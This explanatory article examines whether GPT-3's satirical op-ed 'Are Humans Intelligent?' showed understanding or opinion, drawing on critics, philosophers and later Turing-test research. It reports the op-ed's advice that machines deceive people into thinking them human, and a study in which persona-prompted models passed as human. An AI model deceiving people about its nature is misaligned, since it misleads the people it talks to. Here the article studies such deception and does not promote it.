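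The researchers examined 200 flagged articles from their sample of 186,507, each from a different American newspaper, and found that only seven told readers about the use of AI. In this respect, the flagged articles from 2025 were more like Porr's blog than like Sabeti's essay or the Guardian's. Writers have an obvious motive not to disclose their use of AI. Russell and colleagues cite a Pew Research survey in which 56% of Americans said they would have less confidence in a news article if they knew that AI had written it.

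Russell and colleagues recommend that newspapers publish rules for outside contributors and collect a statement about AI use with every submission. They also want reporters to keep a record of how they use AI as they write. If Porr and the Guardian's editors had published such a record in 2020, along with the eight essays, their critics could have judged GPT-3's writing for themselves.

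## Whether the essay shows understanding

A reader impressed by Sabeti's essay might credit GPT-3 with fluent writing, competent reasoning, understanding, or an opinion. Fluent writing is grammatical, suits its genre and stays on topic. Competent reasoning also requires true supporting facts and conclusions that follow from them. Philosophers disagree about what understanding is, but most would expect someone who understands to have some grasp of what the words refer to and to be able to apply it to unfamiliar cases. Someone who holds an opinion believes a claim and still believes it when the question is worded differently.

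People often write fluently without understanding or believing what they say. A student can write a polished essay about a novel he has not read, and a barrister can argue well for a client she thinks is guilty. The op-ed is obviously fluent, so the dispute is about whether GPT-3 understood or believed what it wrote. The argument for understanding is roughly that the essay is coherent and funny, that nobody could write such a text without some grasp of its subject, and that GPT-3, which wrote it, must therefore have had some.

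The claim that GPT-3 wrote the essay raises the fewest problems. Sabeti, who certainly understood the jokes, chose which ones readers saw, which partly explains why the essay has so few dull paragraphs. But he could only choose from what GPT-3 produced, so his selection doesn't explain why there were good paragraphs to choose. However patient he was, he could not have got the shouting match in the crowded room from a program that typed letters at random.

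### Faults in the reasoning

The essay is less coherent than it seems on a first reading. Its list of abandoned beliefs includes the Sun going round the Earth and, as a separate later stage, the Earth being the centre of the universe, which is nearly the same belief. Four sentences in a row begin "Then they thought", and GPT-3 probably continued the pattern after it had no more errors to list. That would explain why the list includes the expanding universe, which is still accepted.

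The essay's main argument also supports the opposite of the thesis Sabeti asked for. The narrator reasons that intelligence can't mean forming correct hypotheses, because humans are so bad at it. This counts against the definition only if humans are intelligent. Someone who doubted that, as Sabeti's prompt required, would keep the definition and conclude that humans don't meet it. Defining intelligence as "whatever humans do" instead makes humans intelligent automatically.

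The definition of intelligence also keeps changing, and its versions are not equivalent. A stone, for example, would meet the version about doing nothing but not the one about screaming at people. In the last paragraph, the narrator tells machines that they can fool people into thinking they are intelligent, but by the essay's own definition, a machine that does what humans do would actually be intelligent.

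The argument about consciousness depends on two meanings of "bad". The brain is a bad computer in the sense that it calculates slowly, and the narrator infers that consciousness must be bad in the sense of unpleasant. The narrator makes a similar mistake when he claims that computers run programs "much more complex than anything a human could write", since humans had written nearly all of those programs as of 2020.

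The essay says that the brain changes its mind when it disagrees with the mouth, but in the quarrel meant to illustrate this, the brain never gives way. The exchange also resembles a known weakness of GPT-3. OpenAI's researchers had warned that its longer texts sometimes repeated or contradicted themselves. Sabeti's first *GPT-3* post includes an invented interview in which Anderson Cooper tells Kanye West that he will not win the presidency. It ends with "No, you're not" and "Yes, I am", repeated three times. The op-ed's quarrel is better than the interview's, because the insults change and the narrator eventually returns to the explanation.

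A mistake is evidence against understanding only if a writer who understood the subject would have been less likely to make it. Because the essay is satire, such a writer might have made any of these mistakes on purpose, as a joke. The successes are ambiguous too, since an absurdity produced by chance can look like wit.

The paragraph on anger is the best evidence that the essay shows understanding. To follow it, a reader has to keep track of what several people believe about one another. *Are Humans Intelligent?* never confuses these beliefs during the row, although it does in the quarrel a few paragraphs earlier. But advice columns and novels are full of arguments that escalate this way, so GPT-3 had many examples to follow. A better test would have been to change the situation, for example by having one bystander know what started the row, and ask GPT-3 what that person would do.

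### Does good writing require understanding?

When a person writes well about a subject, we can usually infer that they understand it, because people have few other ways to produce 1,500 relevant words. But GPT-3 had trained on far more human writing than anyone could read in a lifetime, and it might have learned how such essays go without learning anything about brains or anger.

MIT Technology Review took roughly this view of GPT-3 in general on 20 July 2020. The full headline of *OpenAI's new language generator GPT-3 is shockingly good* added "and completely mindless". The article compared the model's successes to "cut-and-paste jobs" and the model to a vast scrapbook of snippets. It also conceded that what was going on inside GPT-3 "isn't clear", so "completely mindless" was a stronger claim than the article could support.

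In August, MIT Technology Review published a more detailed case, *GPT-3, Bloviator*, in which the AI entrepreneur Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis described short scenes they had asked GPT-3 to continue. A colleague, Douglas Summers-Stay, ran the tests because OpenAI had not given Marcus and Davis access. In one scene, a thirsty person with a cold adds a teaspoon of grape juice to some cranberry juice, cannot smell it, and drinks it. GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." In another, GPT-3 sent a lawyer with a stained suit to court in a bathing suit. A third scene began with someone stirring lemonade with a cigarette, and GPT-3 ended it with the founding of the Cremation Association of North America.

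Some of these failures are as ambiguous as the op-ed's. A story that mentions an absent-minded addition to a drink and a blocked nose sounds like a poisoning, and a human asked for the next line might well have the drinker die too. The cremation business is harder to excuse. All six examples in the article are failures, so Marcus and Davis's readers saw a selection, as Sabeti's did, but unlike Sabeti, the two critics linked to a complete list of their experiments.

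Sabeti had already given the standard defence in his *GPT-3* post on prompts, writing that if GPT-3 fails, "that only proves that your prompt didn't work". Marcus and Davis tested something close to this by turning the juice scene into a multiple-choice question, with an introduction explaining that some mixtures were dangerous and others fine. GPT-3 correctly chose "safe". They replied that a user can't know in advance which wording will work. One right answer out of two options is also weak evidence, since guessing would be right half the time.

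Sabeti's point is sound but limited. A person who fails an exam set in a language he reads badly may still know the subject. But if no failure ever counts against the model, its defenders can never be proved wrong. A long run of failures under sensible prompts eventually becomes good evidence that the model lacks the ability. Selected successes like the op-ed are limited evidence too, because they don't show how often the model succeeds, and someone who understands a subject should get it right fairly often.

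Marcus and Davis said GPT-3 failed because it had learned only correlations between words and carried out "a massive act of cutting and pasting". There was already some evidence against the literal version of this. OpenAI's researchers gave GPT-3 2,000 three-digit addition problems, with worked examples in the prompt, and it got 80.2% right. They searched the training data for the same problems and found only 17. Many of the wrong answers came from failing to carry a 1, which suggests that GPT-3 was attempting the calculation rather than looking up a stored answer. With four digits the score fell to about 25%, so whatever procedure it had learned was unreliable. GPT-3 also coped with invented words. Told that to "screeg" something is to swing a sword at it, it wrote, "We screeghed at each other for several minutes".

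Later evidence counts against the theory that language models in general only cut and paste. By 2026 such models had proved mathematical conjectures that had been open for decades, and those proofs did not appear in any existing text. If recombining known techniques counts as cutting and pasting, then mathematicians do it too, and the description is no longer a criticism. The proofs are not evidence of what GPT-3 understood, however, because the later models had different training and far greater abilities.

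The philosophers in *Philosophers On GPT-3* were divided. David Chalmers of New York University thought GPT-3 showed "at least a weak form of intelligence", if behaviour is the measure. He argued that predicting text really well takes some general abilities, so GPT-3's mindless training might produce them. He was more doubtful about understanding, because GPT-3 never connected its words to perception or action. He asked whether such a system could understand happiness and anger "just by making statistical connections". The op-ed's account of a row illustrates the problem, because it describes the behaviour of angry people accurately but would read the same whether or not its author understood anger.

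Shannon Vallor, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, was firmer in denying that GPT-3 showed understanding. She regards understanding as a continuing labour through which people build and repair their connections to others and to the world, and she thought no isolated behaviour could amount to it, "no matter how clever". Her example was an essay on whether AI can be conscious, which GPT-3 wrote from a prompt by Raphaël Millière and in which it reversed its position every few sentences. Sabeti's essay is more consistent, since the narrator's low opinion of humans never wavers, although its definition of intelligence shifts. This would presumably not change Vallor's mind, because on her account no single text could show understanding, even if it were flawless or written by a human. We credit human authors with understanding because we know, or assume, that they have lives beyond the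 essay.

A reader commenting on the collection complained that several contributors had called GPT-3's processing mindless without much argument. The commenter pointed out that the network builds many internal representations of how the earlier words relate to one another as it predicts each word, and that in 2020 researchers had barely begun to interpret them. This is a reasonable objection to both sides. If understanding depends on how a system produces its text, studying the network might settle whether GPT-3 understands, but reading the op-ed could not.

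### Opinions to order

The evidence that GPT-3 held the op-ed's opinions is much weaker than the evidence that it understood them. The same model wrote a piece scornful of humans for Sabeti and a reassuring one for the Guardian, and each time a person had put the position in the prompt.

Amanda Askell, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in the Daily Nous collection that GPT-3 answered as whichever speaker the prompt introduced. It praised science if the speaker was Sarah, who likes science, and criticized it if the speaker was Bob, who thinks science is nonsense. She attributed this to the training data, which many different people had written. She said the model had no coherent identity or set of beliefs across contexts, and Chalmers compared it to a chameleon.

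Someone who writes to order can still have opinions. A speechwriter who works for both parties can have political views of her own, and if we asked her about them privately, she would probably give much the same answer a week later. Any such question to GPT-3 was another prompt, and the answer depended on how the user worded it.

After Daily Nous published the collection, people used GPT-3 to write replies to it, usually generating a few and posting the best. In one, the speaker calls itself "a cold, calculating machine" that cannot feel pain or enjoy anything, then says it is responding only "to defend my honor". Chalmers answered a commenter in the same way, running the questions through GPT-3 two or three times until it produced answers he could endorse as his own opinion.

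Regina Rini, a philosopher at York University in Canada, described well where the opinions came from when she called GPT-3 a statistical abstraction of "the contents of millions of minds", as expressed in their writing. On that view, the op-ed's contempt for humanity is real but comes from people, who had been complaining in print about war, bad government and witch hunts long before GPT-3 did.

### Passing for human

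OpenAI's researchers had measured how convincing GPT-3's prose was. They gave it the titles and subtitles of 25 news articles and had it generate an article of about 200 words for each, with software choosing the outputs so that nobody could pick the best. About 80 Americans judged whether a human or a machine had written each article. Excluding "don't know" answers, they were right 52% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They were right 86% of the time on articles from a deliberately bad model. In a second test with articles of about 500 words, participants were again right 52% of the time.

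The result is strong evidence of fluency, and it came from typical outputs, but it is poor evidence of anything deeper. In the article that readers found easiest to detect, about the actor Joaquin Phoenix's plans for an awards ceremony, a television host tells him "you can change your mind" three times in a row. Only 61% of the judgments identified it as machine-written. Readers who accepted the repetition were presumably not checking whether the article made sense.

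The op-ed closes by advising machines to say agreeable things and insult people in order to pass the Turing test. Jones and Bergen (2026) reported what works in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*. Each judge exchanged messages with a human and a machine at the same time for up to five minutes, then said which was the human. The study covered 1,023 of these games, with students and paid online participants.

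| Machine | Prompt | Judged to be the human |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | With persona | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | With persona | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Without persona | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | Without persona | 36% |
| ELIZA, a rule-based program from the 1960s | None | 23% |
| GPT-4o | Without persona | 21% |

The persona was an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. When GPT-4.5 played this persona, judges chose it over the real human nearly three times in four. GPT-5 with the same persona still won 59% of the time when the researchers extended the conversations to 15 minutes.

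The results give the narrator's advice a little support. Some judges took ELIZA for a human because it was sarcastic or because, as one put it, "I don't think AI would be so rude". But ELIZA still lost more than three quarters of its games, and nobody tested insults or flattery separately. The results better support the narrator's broader idea that people do not recognize one another by their intelligence. Judges tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12% of games and made small talk in 61%. One of the more reliable reasons for calling a witness human was that the witness didn't know something, which fits well with the essay's idea that humans can be identified by their mistakes.

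Jones and Bergen suggest that the Turing test now measures humanlikeness rather than directly measuring intelligence. Turing argued that if we cannot tell the machine from the person, we have no grounds for calling only the person intelligent. That argument is harder to use when the judges mostly make small talk.

Without the persona, GPT-4.5 usually failed to convince the judge that it was human, even though its instructions said that it was in a Turing test and should do so. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen said that the models could appear humanlike but were perhaps less able "to figure out what it would take". GPT-3 had produced a paragraph of advice on that subject in 2020. The op-ed is evidence that GPT-3 could give such advice, but not that it could act on it. The researchers did not test GPT-3.

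### Sabeti on AGI and its risks

Sabeti never claimed that the op-ed proved anything about understanding. In his *GPT-3* post three weeks earlier, he said that AGI might not be far off, but he based this on the range of things GPT-3 could write, which is a better reason than any single essay.

By 2023 Sabeti was more frightened than amused, and on 2 April he began a Twitter thread with "I'm scared of AGI" (Sabeti, 2023). He said he had invested in two AGI companies and had dozens of friends at DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google Brain, almost all of whom were worried. He cited a survey of 738 machine-learning researchers in which 48% gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, and asked readers to imagine nuclear engineers saying the same of a new reactor. He also cited a poll of 44 people in AI safety whose average estimate was about 30%, though people who choose that work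 are likely to be more worried than most.

His main argument was that nobody knows, even in theory, how to describe human values to a mind much smarter than ours. He thought laws work because the people who interpret them share the same basic emotions. He also said he had come to trust the large AI laboratories less, because they seemed to be starting the kind of arms race they had warned against. He was "generally the last person to advocate for government intervention", but thought it could be warranted.

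Sabeti had this worry before GPT-3. He recalled telling people about it "10 or 15 years ago", which would be between about 2008 and 2013, and getting the impression that they thought he was a nut. In the thread he discussed GPT-4, which looked to him "two paperclips and a ball of yarn away from being AGI". He expected objections about his investments and added that the companies he had backed were explicitly focused on safety.
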